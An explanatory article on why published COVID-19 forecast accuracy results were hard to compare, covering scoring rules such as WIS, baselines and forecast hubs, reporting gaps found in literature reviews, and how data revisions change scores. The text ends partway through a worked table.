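# Why COVID-19 forecasting results were hard to compare: data revisions, changing reporting practices and unequal time granularity

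## What does it take to compare two COVID-19 forecasts?

A COVID-19 forecast is a prediction of how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths will appear in official counts over the coming days or weeks. Universities, government agencies, companies and private individuals began publishing forecasts in March 2020, and health departments and hospitals used them to plan staffing, order supplies and schedule elective surgery. By May 2022, one public collection in the United States held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022, *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*).

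A forecast predicts what will happen, so anyone can check it later against the count. A scenario projection, which estimates what would happen under an assumption such as schools staying closed, is hard to score because the assumption seldom comes true in full.

Published error figures often cannot show which COVID-19 model forecast best, because the size of an error depends on more than the model. It also depends on what the forecaster predicted, how far ahead, and from which data, and on which later count the evaluator used to score the forecast.

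### One forecast from start to finish

In mid-October 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) forecast that about 3,600 people would enter US hospitals with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 in the week ending October 24. CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* gives a 95% prediction interval of 2,500 to 5,800, which is the range that should contain the eventual count with 95% probability.

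The forecast used hospital admissions reported to a federal system, the National Healthcare Safety Network. The latest available week ended October 10, and CDC gave its total as 3,800 admissions "so far reported". Fewer than 80% of hospitals nationally, and in each of 31 states, had sent in complete data for that week, so late reports and corrections could still change the total. A change to a published count for a past period is called a revision, and a dataset as it stood on a particular date is called a vintage. The forecasters had the mid-October vintage. Someone who downloads the same series a year later gets a different vintage, which may have another figure for the week ending October 10.

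A model then turns the data into a prediction. The CDC's *Behind the Model* distinguishes statistical models, which extend patterns in past counts, from transmission models, which simulate how infection spreads through a population. Twelve groups contributed 13 forecasts of admissions that week, and the CDC combined them into the single forecast it published.

The target is the quantity being forecast. It is defined by an outcome, a place, a period and a data source, and changing any of these changes the target. Here, the outcome is new laboratory-confirmed admissions, the place is the United States, the period is the week ending October 24, and the data source is the reports to the National Healthcare Safety Network.

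The horizon is the time between the forecast date and the end of the period forecast. The CDC updated its page on October 16, so the horizon is about eight days. Forecasters usually quote horizons in whole weeks, but these labels are imprecise. In October 2020, the US hub treated any forecast submitted from Tuesday, October 6 to Monday, October 12 as "1 week ahead" for the week ending Saturday, October 17. The true horizon could be from 5 to 11 days, although most teams submitted on the Sunday or Monday.

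Once hospitals have reported for the week a forecast covers, an evaluator scores the forecast against the reported count. Revisions keep arriving after that, so the evaluator also has to choose which day's version of the count to use.

### Cases, admissions and deaths

The three main outcomes are not equally hard to forecast. Reported cases respond quickly to changes in the epidemic, but also to changes in who gets tested. Deaths follow infections by weeks, so this month's cases already provide some information about next month's deaths. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) found that in autumn 2020 several models beat a simple "same as last week" forecast for deaths up to three or four weeks ahead, but almost none clearly beat it for cases beyond one or two weeks.

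In September 2021, the US hub cut its main combined forecast to one week ahead for cases and 14 days ahead for admissions because longer forecasts had proved unreliable. The CDC stopped communicating case forecasts that December. The CDC's current hub focuses on hospital admissions, which are more numerous than deaths and which hospitals can prepare for. In June 2025, it also began accepting forecasts of the percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19.

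### Turning a forecast into a score

A point forecast is a single number, such as 3,600 admissions, with no indication of how far off it might be, so most hubs also ask for quantiles. A forecaster gives the outcome a 90% chance of being at or below the 0.9 quantile, and the 0.5 quantile is the median. The US hub of 2020 accepted up to 23 quantiles for deaths and admissions, from 0.01 to 0.99, and up to seven for cases. A full set of 23 provides a median and 11 nested prediction intervals.

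The usual measure for point forecasts is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between forecast and outcome. For N forecasts ŷ₁ … ŷ_N and outcomes y₁ … y_N,

MAE = (1/N) × (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + … + |y_N − ŷ_N|).

For forecasts in quantile form, the standard measure in COVID-19 work is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain in detail. Its building block is the score of one interval. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, so that α is 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. Its interval score is

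IS(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y falls below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y falls above u.

An interval that contains the outcome costs only its width. One that misses costs its width plus a penalty proportional to the size of the miss, and the penalty is steeper the more confident the interval was supposed to be. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

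WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS(α₁) + … + (α_K/2) × IS(α_K)] / (K + ½).

A small example shows the arithmetic. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, consider a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. Add a median of 50. The absolute error is 20, which is also the MAE, since there is only one forecast. The interval is 20 wide and misses by 10, so its score is 20 + (2/0.5) × 10 = 60. The WIS is then (½ × 20 + 0.25 × 60) / 1.5, or about 16.7. (The paper labels the penalty of 40 as one for underprediction, but a forecast whose whole interval lies above the outcome was too high.)

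Suppose a second forecaster had given the same median with a 50% interval from 25 to 75. The absolute error is again 20, but the interval contains the outcome, so it is penalized only for its width of 50, and the WIS falls to 15. Had the outcome been 50, the order would reverse, with a WIS of about 3.3 for the narrow interval and 8.3 for the wide one. Both forecasters have the same MAE in either case, but the WIS is lower for the narrow interval when the forecast is close and lower for the wide one when it is not.

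Lower is better for both measures, and both are in the units of the count, here deaths or admissions. The WIS is also a proper score, so forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Without intervals, it reduces to the absolute error of the median. It also does so when a forecast puts all its probability on one value, so Bracher and colleagues could plot the teams that gave only point forecasts for Germany and Poland alongside the rest. The comparison is sound if the point forecast is a median. The US hub let teams submit a single "best" number, typically a mean or a median, and the two can differ substantially in a skewed distribution.

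### Baselines, ensembles and hubs

An average WIS of 30 is hard to interpret on its own because it could be excellent for California in January and very poor for Vermont in June. Evaluators therefore add a baseline, a simple reference forecast that any serious model should beat. The US hub's baseline used the most recent weekly count as its median and based the spread around it on past week-to-week changes. In the October 2026 example, its median would have been 3,800. The simplest form of relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's, so a value below 1 means the model did better than the baseline.

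But how hard a baseline is to beat depends on the course of the epidemic. German cases stayed on a plateau for roughly half of the ten weeks that Bracher and colleagues studied, so a forecast of no change was often right, and models that extrapolated the earlier growth overshot.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. The US hub at first averaged its members' values at each quantile level, then switched to the median in late July 2020. A single extreme forecast can change an average a lot but has little effect on a median. Ensembles have become a second standard of comparison, much harder to beat than the baseline.

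The forecasts that go into an ensemble usually come from a forecast hub, a public project that fixes the outcomes and the format in advance and collects forecasts from many teams on one schedule. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, and similar hubs followed for Germany and Poland and for Europe as a whole. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem that hubs address: modelers had predicted so many different outcomes, and judged the predictions by so many different measures, that it was hard to tell which model worked best for any outcome.

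The US hub also recorded when each forecast was made. It time-stamped every submission and required it within two days of the stated forecast date, with a few exceptions such as the repair of a coding error. This makes prospective evaluation possible, in which researchers score forecasts that teams submitted before anyone knew the outcome. In retrospective evaluation, a researcher generates forecasts for past dates as if the outcome were still unknown. This is faster, takes fewer resources, and is the only way to test a new method on an old wave. Bracher and colleagues warn that it often makes models look too good, and that some benefit of hindsight remains even when researchers imitate the noisy, delayed data of the time.

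### The conditions for a fair comparison

A difference between two scores reflects a difference between two models only if everything else is equal. In practice, this requires six conditions. Later sections describe how COVID-19 forecasting failed to meet them.

1. The target and its data source are the same. Teams in the German and Polish hub could aim at either of two series, one from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and one from Johns Hopkins University, so the organizers scored every forecast against each in turn. New deaths and cumulative deaths are different targets too. An error of 500 is 10% of a week with 5,000 deaths, but 0.25% of a running total of 200,000.

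2. Both forecasters had the same information on the forecast date. A retrospective study meets this condition only if it feeds the model the vintage of that date. If it uses finalized data, a late version downloaded after most revisions, the model may benefit from information leakage: it draws on corrections that did not yet exist. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, write that retrospective studies regularly get this wrong. Hindsight can also enter through the design of a model. *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* compares models trained on simulated epidemics with the US hub's real-time forecasts, and cautions that the simulator itself dates from after the pandemic and may reflect what people had learned from it.

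3. The same version of the outcome decides both scores. Cramer and colleagues scored death forecasts against the data as they stood on November 16, 2021. The European hub's rules, in *Targets and horizons*, instead take the count as it stands four weeks after the target date and ignore later changes. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give one forecast two scores. In the worked example above, a revision of the outcome from 30 to 42 would cut the WIS from 16.7 to 6 without any change in the forecast.

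4. Time granularity and horizon match. Time granularity is the length of the period that each data point covers: a day, a week or a month. The US hub collected admissions forecasts by the day and case forecasts by the week, and an average error of 100 means something different in each. As for the horizon, the baseline's average WIS for weekly deaths in US states was 35.8 at one week ahead and 70.1 at four. A study that reports only one-week forecasts will show smaller errors than one that averages over a month, whatever the quality of the models.

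5. The forecasts cover the same weeks and places. A team that sat out the winter surge of 2020–21 avoided some of the largest errors of the pandemic. Places differ as much as weeks do: Cramer and colleagues left national forecasts out of their averages because the large numbers would have dominated them, and left out the territories because models often predicted zero or very few deaths there correctly. Where teams had missed weeks, the German and Polish study filled each gap with the worst score that any other team had received for the same target, to discourage teams from skipping difficult weeks. The US evaluation adjusted for the difficulty of the forecasts that each team did make.

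6. The score is the same. During the first year of the pandemic evaluators used percentage errors, squared errors, the WIS and scores based on likelihood, as Yogurtcu, Rodriguez Messan and colleagues (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, recount.

*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) includes most of these points in a checklist for authors, developed with a panel of 46 modelers and users of models. Under the checklist, authors report the target, data source, horizon, accuracy measure and comparator model, and state whether the forecasts were prospective or retrospective. Because the checklist covers only reporting, two papers can follow it fully and still have results that can't be compared, although readers will be able to see why.

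The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Bracher and colleagues construct two forecasts of the same count, one with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31, the other with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The outcome is 190. The first forecast gets the better logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better), because its wider spread left slightly more probability that far out. The second gets the better WIS, because its quantiles lie closer to 190 (88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better, according to Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*). The second forecast was arguably more useful to a hospital planning beds, since its 95% quantile, the pessimistic case, called for 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first.

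## How comparable were the published results?

Readers could rarely compare one published COVID-19 forecast with another. *International COVID-19 mortality forecast visualization* (2021) reports that by the end of 2021 there were thousands of forecasts of deaths alone, many with their own methods, assumptions and formats. Some research groups never released the information needed for a comparison, such as their old forecasts or their error on later data. Others reported an error, but for a combination of place, period and quantity that no one else had forecast. Three literature reviews indicate how common each problem was.

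### Which models had dated forecasts?

An evaluator needs a dated copy of a forecast to check it afterwards. In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) screened 386 published and unpublished models and kept the seven that covered at least five countries, forecast deaths at least four weeks ahead, and had downloadable results and dated copies of earlier forecasts.

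The *Appendix for "Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models"* (2020), from an earlier version of the study, describes how the team searched for models. They searched PubMed for journal articles and medRxiv for preprints, using "COVID" or "Coronavirus" together with "Project" or "Forecast". Because many groups never wrote a paper about their model, the team also went through a collection of models curated by the CDC and the Reich Lab.

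Most of the 386 models were excluded for reasons other than a lack of dated, downloadable forecasts, so seven out of 386 is not the share that had them. The earlier version started with 383 models and ended with eight. Of the 383, only 59 covered at least five locations, 39 of those forecast deaths, and 35 of the 39 looked at least four weeks ahead. The team only then checked for public, dated forecasts, which 27 of the 35 lacked. Friedman and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of models fell short for this reason, but the counts support that only for these 35. A US-only model would have failed the published criteria even if the US hub had archived all its forecasts.

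Even the seven models needed a lot of adjustment before they could be compared. One covered 27 countries and another 178. They drew on different sources of death counts, which often disagreed, so the team shifted each forecast to match the reported total on its release date and scored only what came after. The team scored weekly and cumulative totals because the groups released forecasts on different days of the week, and reported deaths are higher on some days than on others. It also grouped the errors by region, month and horizon. Grouping by region mattered because a model that covered only high-income countries would have had a lower average error without being a better model. For models released in October 2020, the median error in cumulative deaths at six weeks was 29.8% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia but 11.4% in high-income countries.

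The authors worked on the forecasting team of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington, and one of the seven models was theirs. They published their data and code, so others can check the calculations, but they also chose the criteria and the measures. Their model ranked first or second at 12 weeks, depending on which release dates they counted. For forecasts released in October alone, a University of Southern California model had the lowest error, at 23.7%, and IHME's had 24.6%. A second analysis used the latest four weeks of releases that could be checked at 12 weeks, which extended into November, and there IHME's model had the lowest error, at 23.6%. A gap this small is weak evidence about which model was better.

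It is also unclear which model "the IHME model" refers to, because the institute changed it with nearly every release. Between March and the end of May 2020, it moved from a fitted curve to a hybrid of the curve and a transmission model, and then replaced the curve. Results averaged over that period describe the group's record and can't be used to judge any one method.

### How did papers test their forecasts?

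*An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA* (Nixon, Jindal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 136 papers released between March 2020 and August 2021, rather than archives of forecasts. Of these, 119 came from journals in the top 10% of their field by citations, and 17 were preprints by teams in the US hub. The review counts a paper as "prospective" if it predicts beyond its data, even if the prediction was published after the outcome was known.

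A review of 136 COVID-19 forecasting papers found that 50% did not express uncertainty and 36% stated no limitations. It checked whether papers evaluated performance only for the 63 with predictions of four weeks or less, because longer projections are hard to score fairly. Of these 63 papers, 16 (25%) gave no error for predictions of data later than the data used to fit the model.

The other 47 did give one, but often on thin evidence:

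| What the paper did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Showed forecasts from a single date | 39 of 63 |
| Showed forecasts from dates more than two months apart | 14 of 63 |
| Compared its model with others in the US hub | 9 of 47 |
| Compared its model with a baseline | 7 of 47 |
| Checked the accuracy of its intervals | 6 of 47 |

A single forecast date may fall on a plateau, when almost any model does well, or just before the trend changes, when most do badly. Omitting a baseline is at least as serious a problem as testing on a single date. Nixon and colleagues cite hub records from September 8, 2021, when only 25% of models had beaten the no-change baseline for cases, although 75% had for deaths. A paper that reports a small error for cases but no baseline may therefore describe a model that did worse than assuming no change.

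Only one of the 14 short-term papers by hub teams relied on a single date, compared with 38 of the other 49. Papers by hub teams were only slightly more likely to express uncertainty. Of their 20 papers, 11 did so, compared with 57 of the other 116.

Several of the reviewers had submitted models to the hub. One co-directed it and had helped write EPIFORGE, the reporting checklist by Pollett and colleagues that the review recommends. These ties probably matter little for simple counts such as the number of forecast dates, but the reviewers concede that some of their categories were subjective, especially performance evaluation and limitations. Papers also used "forecast" and "projection" so inconsistently that the reviewers had to sort papers by horizon instead.

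Limiting the search to top-ranked journals still left 894 of 2,401 papers, so the sample is less selective than that limit suggests. Even so, the reviewers expected it to represent the best of the modeling literature. If they were right, the papers they left out were probably no easier to compare.

### Three errors side by side

Papers that do report an error can still be impossible to rank. Ghafouri-Fard, Mohammad-Rahimi and colleagues (2021), in *Application of machine learning in the prediction of COVID-19 daily new cases*, reviewed work from January 2020 to June 2021. Despite the title, they accepted predictions of either daily or cumulative confirmed cases. A study had to report at least one of four measures. One was the mean absolute error, and the others were:

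- Root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. It is in cases, like the mean absolute error, but large misses count for more.
- Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual count.
- R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared errors to the squared variation of the data around their average. A perfect fit scores 1.

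The review includes these three results, among others:

| Model | Place | RMSE | MAPE (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-fuzzy model | Malaysia | 46.87 | 2.79 | 0.9973 |
| ARIMA | Saudi Arabia | 21.17 | 2.16 | 0.99 |
| ARIMA–wavelet hybrid | Canada, France, India, South Korea, UK | 55.25 to 631.91 | – | – |

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a standard statistical method that forecasts a series from its past values and changes. The hybrid adds a wavelet-based method. A neuro-fuzzy model uses a neural network to tune if–then rules.

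The Saudi model has the lowest RMSE and the hybrid the highest, but this is not a ranking of the models, because RMSE is measured in cases and tends to be larger where there are more of them. The hybrid's RMSE was 11 times as large in one of its five countries as in another, although the method and authors were the same. Given that variation, the difference between 21 and 47 for two models in two countries is very weak evidence that one model is better.

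MAPE removes the effect of size, but the percentages for Malaysia and Saudi Arabia appear to refer to different quantities. Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues describe the Saudi study as a forecast of daily cases. *Prediction of Epidemic Peak and Infected Cases for COVID-19 Disease in Malaysia* (Alsayed, Sadir and colleagues, 2020) gives the Malaysian figures, which make sense only for the running total. An error of 46.87 is 2.79% of about 1,700 cases, but it would be more than a quarter of the roughly 170 new cases Malaysia was reporting each day.

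The Malaysian figures in the table are not forecast errors. Alsayed and colleagues took ten days of data, from March 22 to 31, 2020, and randomly set aside three days (30%) to test the model. A day chosen at random usually has known days on both sides, so the model mostly had to fill gaps. Nixon and colleagues did not count such random splits as an evaluation. The R² of 0.9973 is even less like a forecast result because it comes from the days used to train the model.

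Alsayed and colleagues also made a real forecast, for April 1 to 5. Its RMSE was 96.8, about twice the figure in the table, but its MAPE was lower, at 2.45%, probably because the running total had grown, so a larger error was a smaller percentage of it. Whether the model did better on the forecast or on the random test therefore depends on the measure. The forecast's R² of 0.9964 is weak evidence of skill, because a running total that climbs every day varies widely around its average, so even a mediocre forecast of it can have an R² close to 1.

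The forecast horizons also differ. The Malaysian forecast covered five days, and the hybrid forecast covered ten. The Saudi forecast ran to May 21, 2020. According to *Estimating COVID-19 cases in Makkah region of Saudi Arabia*, it predicted up to 7,668 new cases a day by then if the country did not take strict precautions. That condition makes it closer to a scenario projection than to a forecast.

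Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues run into these problems when they name the best results. They put the Malaysian study first among neuro-fuzzy models, although another study in their review had less than half its RMSE (22.47). That other study also had a lower R² (0.83), so the order of the two studies depends on which measure is used. For ARIMA, they name as best a study with a MAPE of 999.1, presumably by mistake, since lower is better and the Saudi study had 2.16. They conclude that the results cannot be compared, because the researchers did not train and apply their methods on the same data.

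Even the abbreviation MAPE is ambiguous. Ghafouri-Fard and colleagues use it for the mean of the percentage errors, and Friedman and colleagues use it for the median. A few very large errors can greatly increase the mean while barely changing the median, and percentage errors can easily be very large when counts are small. Friedman and colleagues give the example of forecasting three deaths when one occurred, an error of 200%.

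### Missing information and different tasks

Outsiders cannot score a model if its group has released no dated forecasts. The earlier IHME count found no such forecasts for 27 of the 35 models that reached its last step. Public archives would solve this. Papers that report no error on later data need better reporting, which checklists such as EPIFORGE address.

The problem with the Malaysian paper is instead the lack of a comparison. Alsayed and colleagues state the dates, the split, the formulas and the results, so a reader can work out what they did. But they tested no other model or baseline on April 1 to 5, so a reader cannot tell whether their 2.45% error is lower than the error from simply adding 170 cases a day. Someone would have to run other models on the same task, or at least calculate a baseline for it, because more detail in the paper would not answer the question.

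Among the short-term papers that Nixon and colleagues reviewed, the lack of a shared task seems to have been the more common problem. Sixteen papers reported no error on later data, while 38 reported an error but did not compare their model with others in the hub. The two groups of problems overlap, however, because many of the papers that reported an error did not explain how it was calculated. The reviewers ask for basic facts such as the training dates, the forecast dates and how errors were averaged.

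In 2021 the developers of EpiBench, a platform for testing epidemic forecasting methods, complained that the field had no benchmark. Hubs gave their members a shared task, but results from two hubs can still disagree. *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, a systematic review, notes that the ensemble was the most accurate forecast in the US evaluation, while individual models did best in Germany and Poland. The review calls for a consensus on how to evaluate such models. Without one, it is hard to know whether ensembles worked less well in Germany and Poland or the two studies tested them differently.

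## How were COVID-19 counts revised, and which version should score a forecast?

As the first section showed, revising a count can change a forecast's score even when the forecast stays the same. It can also change which of two models scores better, so the size and timing of revisions matter to anyone who ranks models.

### Why a published count changes

Most revisions come from late reports. A patient sees a doctor on Monday, the practice files the insurance claim two weeks later, and the count of COVID-19 visits for that Monday goes up by one. Researchers call this backfill. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) reports that further claims and corrections can take days to weeks to arrive, and that backlogs often delay test results. But *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* (Tang, Rumack and colleagues,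 2025) shows that in most states, the insurance claims count of COVID-19 visits on August 1, 2021, was still changing after 180 days.

Corrections can also lower a count. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) describe how a number of hospitalizations in the German state of Bremen disappeared from the record on January 12 and 13, 2022, presumably because the first reports were wrong. A health department may move cases from one date to another or reclassify them under a new definition. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) calculated weekly cases by subtracting one Saturday's running total from the next Saturday's. When a state removes cases from its running total, this method can give a negative number of new cases, as it did for Missouri in April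 2021.

How much a late report changes past figures depends on which date the source assigns to each event. The Johns Hopkins series that Lopez and colleagues used assigns each case to the day the health department reported it. If a department uploads a batch of old cases, the count jumps that day, and earlier counts stay the same unless someone redistributes the cases. The insurance data use the date of the visit, so every late claim changes an earlier figure.

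Germany's hospitalization figures were especially prone to revision. The official measure counted hospitalized COVID-19 patients by the date on which the local health authority registered their positive test. A patient whose test was registered on December 1 but who entered the hospital on December 15 was therefore added to the figure for December 1. This meant that figures would have risen after publication even if hospitals had reported every admission immediately. The figure published on the same day contained only 50–60% of the hospitalizations eventually recorded for that date. It was about 85% complete after 14 days, and it still rose by more than 3% after 70 days.

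Completeness also varied by place. Same-day figures were more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony and Hamburg. From November 2021, German states tied restrictions to same-day figures, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospitalizations per 100,000 people. At those rates, a same-day figure of 3 would eventually rise to less than 4 in Bremen but more than 6 in Saxony.

Revisions to percentages are less predictable than revisions to counts. Late reports usually raise a count, but they can raise or lower the share of doctor visits due to COVID-19, because COVID-19 visits and total visits both grow as late claims arrive, but at different rates.

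### One week's count on five dates

The table shows how one week's count can change as it is revised. The counts come from an example in *Back2Future* (Kamarthi, Rodríguez and Prakash, 2021), and the dates were added here for illustration. The last column shows how far each count is from the settled count of 404, as a percentage of 404.

| Week ending | Published on | Count | Distance from settled count |
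|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2020 | October 5 | 223 | 45% |
| October 3, 2020 | October 12 | 236 | 42% |
| October 3, 2020 | October 19 | 236 | 42% |
| October 3, 2020 | October 26 | 404 | 0% |
| October 3, 2020 | November 2 | 404 | 0% |

A file that lists only the week and the count cannot hold this history, because each new figure overwrites the last. Each record also needs to show when the source published the figure. COVIDcast, a public database that the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University has run since April 2020, stores both the date the events happened (the "time value") and the date the figure was published (the "issue date"). When a source changes a figure, COVIDcast adds a record with the same time value and a new issue date, and keeps the old record.

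A user can then request the data as of a particular day. For the week in the table, a request for the data as of October 20 would return 236. A request without a date would return 404, because COVIDcast returns the most recent issue by default. That default suits someone who wants to know what happened in October, but it is wrong for testing how a model would have performed on October 20. A later section covers the problems it can cause in such tests.

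By late 2021 the database held more than 170 series from 12 sources. Some, such as the Johns Hopkins counts, were already public, but Reinhart and colleagues copied them because many sources keep no convenient record of their own revisions.

The earliest value in an archive is not always the first published value, even when the archive records both dates. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, a proposal for forecasting economic statistics, points out that a series may enter an archive after its publisher has already revised it many times. A researcher therefore has to check the archive's coverage before treating its earliest value as the first one published.

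### How large were the revisions, and how long did they last?

Kamarthi and colleagues define two measures. The backfill error is the one in the last column of the table. If d_r is the value published r weeks after the week it describes, and d_final is the settled value, then

backfill error = |d_r − d_final| / |d_final|.

The stability time is how long the backfill error takes to fall below 5% and stay there. For the example above, the paper gives a stability time of 4, because the error stays below 5% from the fourth published value onward. The fourth value comes only three weeks after the first, so the paper's stability times may be a week longer than the actual wait.

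These measures were applied to weekly deaths and 20 other series that forecasters used as inputs, including hospital admissions, test results, phone-based mobility data and symptom surveys. The data covered all 50 US states and 30 weeks from June to December 2020, which gave more than 30,000 revision histories.

Death counts were revised relatively little. The first published count was off by about 5% on average and took about three weeks to settle. Some errors were much larger, such as the 48% backfill error in the national death count in the first week of June 2020. The input series took about four weeks to settle on average, with a range from one week to 21. For the median series, including deaths, the first value was off by 32%.

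The five most heavily revised series had a mean backfill error of 1,743%, compared with 1.6% for the five least revised. An ordinary undercount cannot produce an error above 100%, since even a first count of zero is only 100% below the settled value. Larger errors require a first value more than twice the settled one, or a settled value close to zero. Mobility data can easily be close to zero because they are often expressed as a change from normal. The median of 32% is therefore a better guide than any of the averages.

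The revisions followed five common patterns. Values fell within a week, rose over two to five weeks, stayed flat apart from an occasional spike, rose very late, or changed after eight to ten weeks. No pattern was limited to one state or one series, so a forecaster could not apply a fixed correction to each state or series.

Kamarthi and colleagues treated the last value in their dataset as final. For the latest weeks, that value came only about seven weeks after the first one, so series that keep changing for six months, like the insurance claims from August 2021, would look more stable than they are.

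The paper also measured what revisions do to scores. It took five leading sets of forecasts from the US hub, including the hub's ensemble, and calculated their mean absolute error for weekly deaths twice, once against the first published counts and once against the settled ones. The error was 9.6 lower on average with the first published counts, so early scoring made the models look better than they were. (The paper's results for individual states conflict. It names Texas as the state with the largest gap, at 22.63, but later gives 10.8 for Texas and 22.52 for Georgia.)

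Scoring forecasts against early counts affects comparisons between models if it helps some more than others. Kamarthi and colleagues correlated the size of the revisions with the difference between a model's errors on early and revised counts. The correlation was between −0.29 and −0.47 for four of the five models and 0.11 for the other. These correlations are weak to moderate and come from only five models, but they suggest that the choice of version can have this effect.

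### Can the revisions themselves be forecast?

Anyone who knows how a source usually revises its figures can estimate the settled value early. Forecasters can use the estimate as an input, and evaluators can use it to score forecasts sooner.

Back2Future, a method by Kamarthi and colleagues, adjusts an existing model's forecasts. A neural network links series that have had similar revisions in the past. It combines their histories with the model's earlier forecasts and the counts that followed to produce a correction γ between −1 and 1. The adjusted forecast is (1 + γ) times the original. On data from January to June 2021, which the team had not used to design the method, the adjustment cut the mean absolute error of the US hub's ensemble by 5.3% at two weeks ahead and 4.4% at four. The largest improvement among the five models was about 10%. When the team used the same network to estimate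 settled death counts for scoring, the gap between early and late errors shrank from 9.6 to 4.4.

Tang and colleagues, who belong to the Delphi group, address the revisions directly. Their method, Delphi-RF, takes the figure available today for a given date and predicts what the figure for that date will be after a fixed number of days, the target lag. The prediction is a set of quantiles. The model's inputs are:

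- the seven-day average as currently reported
- the day of the week, and whether it is the first week of the month
- the latest figures for the previous day and for the same day a week earlier, and how far each has moved since its first release

A longer target lag brings the target closer to the settled value, but a model can be trained only on dates whose target is already available. With a 60-day lag, the training data exclude the past two months, so the model can't account for changes in reporting during that time. Tang and colleagues chose lags that captured roughly 90% of the eventual count, with a maximum of 60 days.

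They tested the method on three sets of daily COVID-19 data:

| Data | Forecasts made | Target lag |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient insurance claims, all states | June 2021 – January 2023 | 60 days |
| Share of antigen tests that were positive, by state | May 2021 – December 2022 | 45 days |
| Confirmed cases in Massachusetts | July 2021 – June 2022 | 14 days |

The baseline takes the latest reported seven-day average at face value. Tang and colleagues calculated the WIS on a logarithmic scale and converted it to an approximate percentage error, shown here for models trained on 180 and on 365 days of data:

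| Quantity | Days since the event | Baseline | Delphi-RF, 180 days | Delphi-RF, 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in Massachusetts | 1 | 1,189% | 13% | 16% |
| COVID-19 share of insurance claims | 0 | 57% | 17% | 15% |
| Share of antigen tests positive | 0 | 14% | 7% | 6% |
| Number of COVID-19 insurance claims | 14 | over 20% | 13% | 11% |

The 1,189% error means that the first Massachusetts count was typically about a thirteenth of the later one. The percentage is so large because the error was measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats a count that is 13 times too low like one that is 13 times too high. Almost any sensible correction would remove most of that error, so the result for antigen tests, where the method halved an error that was already small, may be more impressive.

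The benefit fades as reports come in. In Massachusetts, where more than 90% of cases were reported within seven days, the benefit came mainly in the first three days. For insurance claims, it was still clear after two weeks.

Delphi-RF did worst when reporting changed suddenly. Its estimates made seven days after the event usually had errors below 15%, but the errors rose during the Omicron wave of November 2021 to February 2022, when record infections strained the reporting system. The model was still using patterns learned from the Delta wave. Early estimates of the outcome are least reliable during a surge, when evaluators would most like to have them.

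Tang and colleagues also compared Delphi-RF with two established programs for the same task, NobBS and Epinowcast. On the daily COVID-19 counts, Delphi-RF was more accurate than NobBS and about as accurate as Epinowcast, but much faster. For one state's insurance claims on one date, Epinowcast took about 40 minutes, while Delphi-RF took 24 seconds to train and less than a second to predict.

### Four versions of the outcome

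Published evaluations have used several versions of the count, and they fall roughly into four groups.

The **first published value** is the figure a source gives when it first reports on a period. German officials applied their thresholds to this value, and Wolffram and colleagues call it the "frozen value" because later reports do not change it.

A forecast can be scored against **the value after a fixed delay**. The European hub's four-week rule is an example. Ahmed defines the outcome more strictly, as the value in force exactly L days after first publication, where L is 180 by default. If the source has published no revision by that day, the first value stands.

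Arık, Shor and colleagues (2021), a team at Google and several universities, used **the value at the end of the horizon** in *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*. Each day they published forecasts for the next 28 days in the United States and Japan, and they scored each forecast with the data available when the 28 days were over. Over eight weeks ending in January 2021, the average error for new deaths was 7.1% for the United States as a whole and 28.8% for Japan. They applied the same rule when they tested the model on earlier dates, although by then they had later versions of the counts.

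An evaluator can score every week's forecasts against the **latest download**, the newest file available when the analysis begins. Cramer and colleagues scored the US hub's death forecasts this way.

### How two models can swap places

On September 26, 2020, two models forecast the week ending October 3, discussed above, and the following week. For the first week, model A gives a median of 230 and a 50% interval from 210 to 250. Model B gives a median of 380 and a 50% interval from 340 to 420. The table shows both models' scores against each version of the count, using the WIS formula for a median and one interval.

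| Version | Count | WIS of A | WIS of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published, October 5 | 223 | 9.0 | 143.7 |
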